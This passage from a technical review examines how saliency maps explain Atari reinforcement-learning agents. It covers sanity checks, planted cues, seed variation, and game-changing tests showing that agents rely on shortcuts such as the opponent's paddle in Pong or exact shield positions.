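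They conclude that none of the methods shows which region mattered most overall. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black covering shows which objects mattered to the agent's choice of move, while occlusion with black shows which objects mattered to its estimate of the situation. SARFA seems the better choice for working out why an agent ran into a ghost.

Weight randomisation and pixel tests can also disagree. Guided backpropagation does badly on weight randomisation tests, but it and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies in the order given by each map.

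Maps that score well on deletion tests can still support different interpretations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applied three gradient-based methods to networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the highest-ranked input altered the decision about half the time, and the three methods' average rates were within two percentage points of one another. Yet for one network design, the plain gradient suggested that capacity and demand dominated the decisions, while integrated gradients pointed to delivery times.

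### Planting a known cue

Researchers would not need these tests if they knew what the agent relied on. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by training new agents to predict the moves of a strong expert agent. They encoded the expert's most probable action as "hint pixels" at the top of every frame, with one pixel position for each action. An agent could predict the moves by reading these pixels and ignoring the game.

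Greydanus and colleagues trained control agents in the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so that these agents had to use the game itself. The controls show whether a map highlights the hint pixels merely because they are bright. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the controls from the other agents by watching them play. The maps of the two groups differed clearly in all three games tested.

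Thirty-one students at Oregon State University also compared a cheating agent with a control agent in Breakout. They watched the same videos twice, first without maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With maps, 18 of the 31 students (58.1%) picked the control agent, up from 11 (35.5%) without them. The maps probably helped, since students said in their own words that they had changed their answer after seeing the first agent attend to "the green dots". But every student saw the videos without maps first, and no comparison group watched them twice without maps, so a second viewing may also have helped. Even with maps, 13 students didn't pick the control agent.

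The students also had to say what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7% of them named the ball for the cheating agent, and with maps the same share named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them, probably because its maps also highlighted the paddle and the bricks.

The experiment is good evidence that the blur method can expose a cue the agent depends on heavily. But Maier and colleagues point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had added the cue themselves. Hint pixels are also easy to detect, because they stay in one place and can be read from a single frame. A ghost moves, and its importance depends on the walls, the power pills and the other ghosts, so the blur method could misjudge ghosts even if it found the hint pixels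 every time.

The approach is hard to extend to ordinary agents because, as Huber and colleagues observe, it isn't clear how an agent making long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem by training their agents to copy an expert, which turns the game into a prediction task with a known answer.

Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games and also supplies gradients. Researchers can use a saliency method to trace a pixel back to the joystick or the game's code, then compare the result with the console's known workings. This tests the method on a complicated system, but it doesn't show what a trained agent relies on.

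### Repeating across seeds and methods

A random seed sets the network's initial weights and affects the games it plays in training, so a feature on one agent's map might be an accident of that agent's training. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of six games, changing only the seed. They made a blur map from every agent for the same 100 screens per game and compared the maps in pairs. The mean correlation was 0.924 across 6,000 pairs, ten for each screen.

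They therefore averaged the five maps in the rest of their study. The result suggests that their maps describe what this training recipe usually produces rather than one odd agent. It doesn't show that the maps are correct, because a method that makes the same mistake on every agent will also produce consistent maps. For example, an edge detector would give identical maps for all five agents, with a correlation of 1.

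Even a high correlation can come mostly from the layout of the screen. Suppose two agents' blur maps each have 256 points, and the same 20 points fall on objects in both. Those 20 get random scores between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and the rest fall on plain background, where the score is always zero. The agents' rankings of the objects are unrelated, but their maps will have a correlation of about 0.73 because both maps are zero across the background. A figure of 0.924 is well above that, but it should be compared with this kind of baseline rather than with zero. The correlation between maps of trained and untrained agents would also be a useful comparison.

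Two agents trained from different seeds can learn different strategies, and faithful maps of them should then differ, so disagreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a map is bad. Afifi's route-planning networks, trained from different seeds, agreed on the most important input only about half the time. Afifi attributes this to many inputs having similar importance, so that small differences change the ranking.

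Two maps of the same agent and screen can also differ because some methods use randomness, such as RISE, which draws random masks, and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that changing a method's seed or other settings can noticeably change the explanation of a single picture, even when average accuracy over many pictures hides the change. A researcher who wants to explain one fatal move in Ms. Pac-Man should therefore repeat the map with other settings, and preferably with another method.

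### Which check catches which error

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a reporting checklist that includes a randomisation check, a test such as deletion or insertion, and a measure of stability. The table shows why one check is not enough. None of these checks tests a researcher's interpretation of a map. Testing that requires changing the game itself.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
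|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The map shows outlines in the picture, or ignores the layer that chooses the move | The map depends on the weights but is noisy or ranks the wrong regions highest |
| Delete or insert the highest-ranked pixels | The bright regions have little effect on the output | The map passes only because it covers pixels in the same way as the test |
| Plant a known cue | The method overlooks something the agent depends on, or highlights it when it is useless | The method finds a simple, fixed cue but misjudges moving objects |
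| Repeat across training seeds | The pattern is an accident of one training run | The method makes the same mistake on every agent |
| Repeat with other methods and settings | The reading depends on an arbitrary choice of method or setting | The methods share a blind spot, such as an empty corridor |

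## Reading a strategy from the maps and testing it by changing the game

A researcher has to work out an agent's strategy by watching its saliency map over many frames and guessing how the agent uses the bright regions. Greydanus and colleagues did this for A3C agents that scored well above human players at Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained each agent for 40 million frames, made videos of its maps and noted what stood out.

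### What the maps of three strong agents suggested

In Pong, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching the agent play without maps, Greydanus and colleagues thought it was luring the opponent toward the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top, but they changed their minds when they saw the maps. While the ball was on its way to the agent, the map was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even on the ball. Once the agent had hit the kill shot, the map was bright only around the ball.

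They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that almost always wins the point. The ball and the opponent move in a completely predictable way, so the agent needs little information from each new frame. If this is right, the agent has overfitted, meaning its skill depends on how one particular opponent moves.

The ball may also be dark on the map because the agent's memory, which the blur doesn't alter, already held the ball's course from earlier frames. A researcher could test this by changing the ball's course in mid-flight. An agent with a fixed routine would miss the ball, while an agent that follows it would adjust.

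The Space Invaders agent looked as if it was aiming, but Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from its play whether it was targeting individual aliens or firing into the thickest part of the block. The policy map highlighted a single alien, and then the value map highlighted the same alien as the agent shot at it. They took this as a sign that the agent aims at one target after another, and that the value map reflects upcoming points. The pattern is hard to see in their example because the value map is also bright on an alien that the agent has just destroyed. Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the cannon, which may help the agent check for bombs or a clear shot.

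The aiming seems to have developed during training. Greydanus and colleagues made maps for copies of the agent saved ten million frames apart. The half-trained copies' maps were bright on the shield in front of the cannon, and the researchers describe these copies as spraying bullets upward without aim. Later copies' maps were bright on targets, including the valuable bonus ship at the top. But the screens came from games played by fully trained agents, so the maps show how a half-trained network responds to another agent's game. Counting a half-trained copy's hits and misses in its own games would better test whether it aimed.

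In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it, destroying bricks. The value map was fairly inactive, even at the best places for a tunnel, until the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for about 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as a "tunneling mode" and report that the agent takes a single frame to enter or leave it.

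### Forty-six claims and three tests

These accounts are plausible, but a different strategy could produce the same maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers test such accounts. It found that 11 of 90 papers used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain the behaviour | Claims with a further test |
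|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All eight claims in the survey that Greydanus and colleagues made about their three strong agents are untested. The survey's count of three tested claims may be slightly too low, because it leaves out the test in which Mott and colleagues added extra fish to Seaquest.

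Two of the three tests involved Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Annasamy and Sycara, whose claims Atrey and colleagues quote, suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, but the agent kept to the same moves and didn't eat it. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared the aliens in a triangular formation. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

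Both agents seem to have been repeating routines. The evidence from Ms. Pac-Man is weak, because ignoring one pellet loses only 10 points and the agent may have had better moves available. The Space Invaders result is more convincing, because the agent's routine stopped it from finishing the level.

The third test was in Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues saw signs that their agent hadn't learned to surface. They then let it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

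Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are too vague to test. One paper describes an agent that noticed a diver in Seaquest but mistook it for an enemy, and it isn't clear what result would prove this wrong. A narrower claim, such as that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies, would be easy to check.

### From a bright region to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to show why a saliency map can't settle such claims. In simplified form, it has these steps:

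1. The game keeps a state in memory, such as the positions of the enemies and the score.
2. The game draws a picture from that state.
3. The network turns the picture into action scores, from which the agent picks a move.
4. Many moves in a row make up the behaviour that a person sees.

A blur changes the picture but not the game's state, so the network may receive a picture that the game would never draw. The claims about strategy concern things like tunnels and enemies, which are part of the state. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend changing the state and letting the game draw the new picture.

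The change also has to isolate what the researcher wants to test. Mirroring a wall of bricks moves the tunnel but keeps it intact, so an agent that understands tunnels should respond in much the same way. Moving the player can alter several things at once, such as which enemies are close and which exits are open. If the agent then behaves differently, the researcher can't tell which of these caused it. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change a "fat-hand" intervention.

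They also propose a template for claims:

$$\{X\} \text{ is salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{R\} \text{ resulting in } \{B\}$$

Here $X$ is a set of things on the screen, $R$ is what the agent has learned to represent, and $B$ is a behaviour. For the aiming in Space Invaders, $X$ could be one alien, $R$ the position of a chosen target, and $B$ moving under that target and shooting it. If this account is correct, moving the alien that is bright on the map a little to the right should move the bright spot and the agent's next shot with it.

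### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims they had formed themselves after noticing patterns in saliency maps. They used Toybox, a set of remade Atari games in which a researcher can set any part of the state. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, using DQN's convolutional network design. For each test they made gradient, blur and object maps, and measured an object's saliency as the average saliency within a box around it.

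The claim about Breakout was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball toward it. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally bright on the saliency map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. The saliency around the tunnel still didn't match the original.

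This is good evidence that the agent had no general concept of a tunnel that applied anywhere on the screen. It may still have learned that a gap in one particular place is valuable, which would be enough if it always digs there. But Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might have aimed at the new tunnel even though its map looked different.

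### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game much like Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player tries to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The agent's maps were nearly always bright on the player's figure and, more surprisingly, often just as bright on the displayed score. The second claim was that the agent follows the same route every time and uses the score to tell how far along it is, which could work because the game is deterministic.

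Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives the correlation between changes in the agent's reward and in the brightness of the score, both compared with ordinary play.

| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
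| Jumps to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Stays fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright on the map as before. The correlations are weak, and the highest, 0.286, accounts for about 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes only one of the four object-map correlations as statistically significant, but the p-values in its appendix make three significant. Some of the correlation may also come from the method. When an agent died, Atrey and colleagues froze its reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, so early deaths affected both measures.

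From the bright score on the map, a researcher could have correctly predicted that changing the score would harm the agent's play. But the map didn't show how much harm each change would do, or what the agent was using the score for.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third claim was that the agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them. When Atrey and colleagues watched the maps, enemies near the player had seemed brighter. They first checked this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play by measuring each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player. Then they moved bright enemies closer or farther away and measured their saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means that an enemy was brighter when it was closer.

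| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The object maps don't support the claim, because the pattern people had picked out by eye was barely there. In ordinary play some of the correlations were positive and others negative, and they nearly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies. (The −0.298 for the second enemy looks like a misprint for −0.030, which is what its p-value of 0.35 implies.)

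The results for the blur maps are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which reports no correlation. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the maps when they were closer to the player, though distance accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation. After the researchers moved the enemies, only the first still showed the effect (p = 0.01), which is weak evidence when five were tested. The effect could also arise because a blur centred on an enemy next to the player blurs the player too.

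The gradient maps add little, because their correlations for the moved enemies are all exactly zero, with p-values of zero. A correlation of zero can't have a p-value of zero.

Distance is also a crude measure of danger in a maze, since an enemy two steps away may be heading in the other direction. An agent might ignore enemies until they are very close and then react strongly, and a straight line fitted to all distances could miss this. So the agent may have kept track of its enemies in a way this test couldn't detect. Even so, a bright ghost next to Ms. Pac-Man on a map doesn't prove that the agent is about to avoid it.

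Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it. Their results support this advice better than any general estimate of how often such readings are wrong, because they tested three claims on two games with one training algorithm, and chose patterns they found unusual, interesting or popular. They also used agents without memory, and warn that repeatedly changing the game would work poorly with agents that have it, such as those that Greydanus and colleagues studied. They did not test the aiming in Space Invaders or the kill shot in Pong.

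### Pong agents that follow the opponent

A later study found that Pong agents relied on the wrong object, the opponent's paddle, and largely ignored the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

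This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play, so an agent that lines up with the opponent also lines up with the ball. They suggest that the opponent may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers.

To find out whether ordinary agents do the same, the researchers tested PPO and DQN agents that receive pixels. When the opponent played as usual but was invisible, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The researchers also tested a version of the game in which the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball, so its position no longer indicated where the ball was going. This version is the fairer test because every object is still visible and looks normal.

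Saliency maps had not revealed this. The maps of the PPO and DQN agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, as a person would hope. They weren't exactly wrong, since the opponent's paddle did matter a great deal. But a person who saw it highlighted would probably assume that the agent was using it to decide where to send the ball, when the agent was using it to find out where the ball was.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem in their readable agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The retrained agents scored 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, where 21 is the maximum, compared with 17.2 for the original agents. They could also play against the invisible opponent. The shortcut therefore gave the original agents no advantage over watching the ball, and one could not tell from the score which object they were using.

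*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same flaw in a small network trained on a remake of Pong. This network received the exact positions of the ball and paddles as numbers, so it didn't have to locate the ball in a picture. A flickering ball therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The maps don't quite support extending this result to the kill shot. Greydanus and colleagues saw little saliency on anything except the agent's own paddle. If the agent had been following the opponent, the opponent should have been bright too, unless the agent was relying on memory.

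### Shifted shields and unfamiliar mazes

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to many more games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their tool, HackAtari, changes a running game by overwriting values in the console's memory. They looked for changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for people. If an agent's score then collapses, added difficulty can't be the cause.

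For comparison, non-professional players recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. The final results cover 128 people and 15 games. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, while most agents' scores fell sharply in most of them. When all the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway stood still, for example, people's average score rose from 18 to 36, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0.

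The table shows three of the games. In the changed Pong, the opponent freezes whenever the ball is coming toward the agent. The changed Space Invaders has its shields three pixels farther right, and the changed Ms. Pac-Man has a different maze. M-DQN and i-DQN are later variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method with a more complex network. The agents' scores are averages over the middle half of their episodes, ranked by score, which leaves out unusually good and bad ones.

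| Player | Pong | Pong, changed | Space Invaders | Space Invaders, changed | Ms. Pac-Man | Ms. Pac-Man, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 4,173 | 475 | 4,232 | 602 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 6,183 | 820 | 3,961 | 1,412 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 3,225 | 1,037 | 3,667 | 328 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 1,406 | 1,158 | 7,225 | 357 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 11,514 | 8,252 | 3,652 | 631 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 238 | 287 | 997 | 674 |
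| Random play | −21 | −21 | 138 | 126 | 244 | 202 |

Four of the five agents went from winning easily at Pong to losing badly. IMPALA was less skilled at the ordinary game but kept most of its score, so some agents depend on the opponent more than others.

The result for Space Invaders is more surprising, because a three-pixel shift on the console's screen is less than two pixels in DQN's shrunken picture, and people often don't notice it. DQN lost 91% of its margin over random play (calculated from the scores above). With a one-pixel shift, its score fell to 1,314. The drops for PPO and IMPALA were much smaller and within the margin of error.

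This should make researchers cautious about interpreting dark shields on a map. Based on maps made with their argmax rule, Huber, Schiller and André suggested that the best strategy in Space Invaders may not need the shields. They studied a different version of DQN, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but at least some agents of this family depend on exactly where the shields are. An agent might use them as landmarks to judge its own position, or it might have learned to fire from fixed spots between them and now hit a shield instead, but we can't tell which from the score.

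In Ms. Pac-Man, every agent did badly in the new maze and could make little use of anything it had learned about ghosts and pellets. DQN lost 90% of its margin over random play, PPO 98% and IMPALA 87%. The agents did no better in two other mazes, where their scores ranged from 176 to 786.

This was also the only one of the 15 games in which people did clearly worse, losing 37% of their margin. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned safe routes that no longer existed. A new maze isn't obviously a simplification, so the collapse in Ms. Pac-Man is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the collapse in Pong. People also had fewer points to lose, since their average of 997 in the original maze was far below every agent's score. In the new maze they scored 674, only slightly more than DQN's 602.

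PPO and IMPALA hold up better to the changes in Space Invaders than to those in Ms. Pac-Man, but this doesn't show that skill at Space Invaders is more robust, because the changes differ in size. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels is a tiny change, while a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes almost every decision. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that they have no common scale for how difficult their changes are.

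They also tested PPO agents that see a masked picture showing only the objects. Against the frozen opponent in Pong, these agents scored 12 points, much better than ordinary PPO's −15. In Ms. Pac-Man, their score fell from 5,195 points to 281 in the new maze. Removing the background evidently helped them play against the frozen opponent, but not in an unfamiliar maze, whose walls the mask hides.

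### What a high score shows

A high score in the game an agent trained on doesn't show which objects the agent uses, or whether its method would still work if the game changed slightly. For example, following the opponent in ordinary Pong works about as well as following the ball, so training doesn't favor following the ball.

The agent may not be pursuing the goal a person would assume. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents could reach fairly high scores by punching monkeys without completing the level. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their readable agents completed it.

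Good play also doesn't guarantee that an agent can predict the game accurately. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practise inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the world models of five such agents and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Pong, the new policies played worse than the original agents.

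Blüml and colleagues go further and conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their Pong results support this for most of the agents they tested. In other games, a collapse in performance could have a different cause. An agent might watch the ghosts closely in the maze it knows and still get lost in another, because it has never had to navigate new corridors. That agent would have failed to generalise even though it was attending to the right thing.

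To separate these causes, researchers need to make many small changes to the game, each to test one explanation. They can make only some of these changes by overwriting the console's memory, because the original code still runs the game. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rebuilds the games from scratch, so researchers can edit objects and rules directly.

These tests cast doubt on the success as well as the failure in the 2015 comparison. If the DQN agent that beat the human tester at Space Invaders also depended on the exact position of the shields, it had learned something much narrower than how to dodge bombs and shoot aliens, even though its score would have been the same.

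## Measuring attention object by object during training

Most readings of saliency maps rest on a few frames from a fully trained agent. A researcher can easily choose frames that fit a story, and can't tell from them whether ten agents trained the same way would produce similar maps. Beylier and colleagues therefore convert the maps into an attention profile, which gives the share of an agent's attention that falls on each object, such as 40% on the ball and 20% on the paddle. They recompute this profile throughout training. Greydanus and colleagues had also looked at partly trained agents, but they compared the maps only by eye.

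### From a map to a profile

The calculation uses LRP, which divides the network's output among the units below it, layer by layer:

1. Collect 50 frames and label the pixels that belong to each object on a chosen list. Every listed object must be visible, and no two may overlap.
2. Run a frame through the network and divide the output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer. Keep the smallest group of units that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance.
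3. For each of these units, pass one point of relevance back to the pixels, and add up what lands on each object.
4. Multiply these sums by the unit's own relevance from step 2, and add up the results over the units.
5. Average over the 50 frames.

As a formula, the attention on object $o_j$ is

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o_j} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $S$ is the group of units kept for frame $x$, $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the part of that unit's one point that reaches pixel $p$. Dividing each result by the sum for all the listed objects turns it into a share.

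The table works through the calculation for one made-up Breakout frame and two hidden units. The first has a relevance of 6 and the second 4.

| Region | Part of unit 1's point | Part of unit 2's point | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4 | 42.5% |
| Paddle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.6 | 20.0% |
| Bricks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 37.5% |
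| Background | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0 | Not counted |

Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the profile comes from the network, not the screens. In Breakout, they also tried collecting new frames at each measurement, and the final profiles were similar. Using anywhere from 5 to 200 frames changed the exact values but not the overall pattern.

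### Four algorithms on four games

Beylier and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average. They trained ten agents for each combination of game and algorithm, all with the same convolutional layers.

In Breakout, all four kinds of agent quickly shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. In the other three games, most of the change in attention also came early in training and was broadly similar across algorithms. An agent can therefore attend to the right objects well before it can play, so a large share of attention on the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, wouldn't show that the agent had learned to escape them.

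Later in training, the algorithms diverged. To measure how much, Beylier and colleagues used analysis of similarities (ANOSIM), a statistical test common in ecology. It computes the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents and ranks the pairs, starting from the most alike. University of Washington's *ANOSIM*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula for the resulting statistic:

$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{n(n-1)/4}$$

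$n$ is the number of agents, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs from the same group (agents trained with the same algorithm), and $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs from different groups. For example, two DQN agents and two PPO agents make six pairs. If the two same-algorithm pairs rank first and third, their average rank is 2, and the other four pairs average 4.25, so $R$ is (4.25 − 2) / 3 = 0.75. $R$ is 1 when every same-algorithm pair is more alike than every mixed pair, and around 0 when the algorithm makes no difference.

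$R$ was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The test software, scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, also shuffles the algorithm labels among the agents to estimate how often chance alone produces an $R$ as high as the real one. All four games had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give.

Agents with similar scores can therefore have reliably different profiles. But $R$ depends only on ranks, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. If every DQN agent put 30% of its attention on the ghosts and every PPO agent put 31%, and all of them split the rest among the other objects in the same fixed proportions, $R$ would be 1. The value of 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man means the algorithms are easy to tell apart, but they may still attend to much the same things.

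The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because each algorithm had its own settings. For example, PPO used a discount factor of 0.98, and the others used 0.99. Still, the result is a good reason not to use maps of PPO or A3C agents to explain DQN's poor score at Ms. Pac-Man.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the comparison for Breakout and Space Invaders with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, using five agents per algorithm. The algorithms again differed, although each object's share of attention depended on the type of map. The Ms. Pac-Man result comes from LRP alone.

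### Changing the colour of the bricks

In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents gradually returned their attention to the bricks. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this made the agents vulnerable, so they tested them with bricks of a different colour. They measured the effect as the change in reward divided by the normal reward. An agent whose score drops from its normal 400 to 20 has a change of −0.95.

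| Algorithm | Attention on the bricks | Normal score | Change with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 60% | About 200 | Close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | About 60% | About 400 | Close to −1 |
| A2C | About 20% | About 400 | About 0 |
| PPO | About 20% | About 400 | About 0 |

QR-DQN normally scored as well as A2C and PPO, so nobody could have predicted its collapse from its score. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent. The collapse therefore wasn't a general reaction to unfamiliar colours.

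This is much stronger evidence than a profile alone, but it compares only two families of algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN both learn Q-values from a replay buffer, and something else they have in common could make them fragile. The bricks may also get a large share in these two agents partly because LRP explains their Q-values, which the remaining bricks help to predict. For A2C and PPO, LRP explains the logits, which only have to rank the moves.

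An agent that gives the bricks a small share of its attention is also protected only against changes to the bricks. PPO did badly when Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent in Pong or changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Ball, paddle, tunnel

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues had already followed DQN's attention in Breakout in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They saved a copy of the network after each of 200 training epochs of 100,000 updates, and tested every copy on the same frames from a game played by the fully trained agent. They did this for six training runs.

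They also used LRP, but adjusted for the size of each object:

$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{total relevance in frame}} \times \frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

An object whose pixels have average relevance gets a score of 1. Suppose the ball in the made-up Breakout frame above covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels, the paddle covers 20 and the bricks cover 1,000. The ball then scores about 600, the paddle about 56 and the bricks about 2, although the bricks' share in the attention profile was nearly as large as the ball's. The profile shows an object's total relevance, while Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure shows how concentrated that relevance is.

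Both choices are valid, but the bricks' 60% share partly reflects how much of the screen they fill. Size can't explain the gap between DQN and PPO, since both processed the same frames. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used an average per pixel in an earlier version of the profile.

In Lapuschkin and colleagues' runs, relevance grew first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. After 40 to 50 epochs, it also began to grow on the tunnel, which they defined as the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks, and it levelled off around epoch 80. The ball stood out before the agent could control the paddle well enough to play, which agrees with the early shift that Beylier and colleagues found.

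Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the depth of the network:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Layers after them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 version | 3 | 2 | Ball, then paddle, then tunnel |
| DQN, 2013 version | 2 | 2 | Ball and paddle about five epochs later; tunnel in two steps, ending higher |
| Small | 3 | 1 | Ball and paddle very early; tunnel never |

The small network has no hidden layer between the convolutional layers and the Q-values. It followed the ball with the paddle but returned only three out of four balls, and its play stayed below human level. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that measurements like these can help distinguish a network's trouble tracking objects from its trouble deciding what to do about them. The small network is a good example of the second, because relevance on the ball and paddle grew faster than in the full network, yet the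 small network played worse.

The size of the replay memory affected when the tunnel became important. With room for only 50,000 moves, relevance on the tunnel began to grow earlier but rose gradually and stayed more diffuse. With five million, relevance shifted to the tunnel later and more abruptly, and ended higher than with the standard one million. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute these differences to a large memory staying full of clumsy early games for a long time and a small one holding too little skilled play.

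Memory size alone can't explain why DQN's attention to the bricks rose unusually early in Beylier and colleagues' results. Their DQN agents had a memory of only 100,000 moves, but their QR-DQN agents had the same amount and showed no such early rise.

The choice of map mattered even more. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated their measurements with gradient maps, the saliency fell around the ball instead of on it, and the tunnel got none at any stage. A researcher using only those maps would have missed the change of strategy. The evidence that the bricks are important to DQN and QR-DQN is stronger, because Beylier and colleagues found this with all four of their methods.

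### When the agent gets stuck

Following relevance over time also helped Lapuschkin and colleagues examine a failure in Breakout. Late in a game, the agent moved its paddle right to catch the ball, missed, and ended up with the paddle half hidden at the edge of the screen. It had to press the fire button to get a new ball, but it kept choosing to move right. The paddle couldn't go any farther, so the picture stayed the same and the agent repeated the same choice forever, unless a random move freed it.

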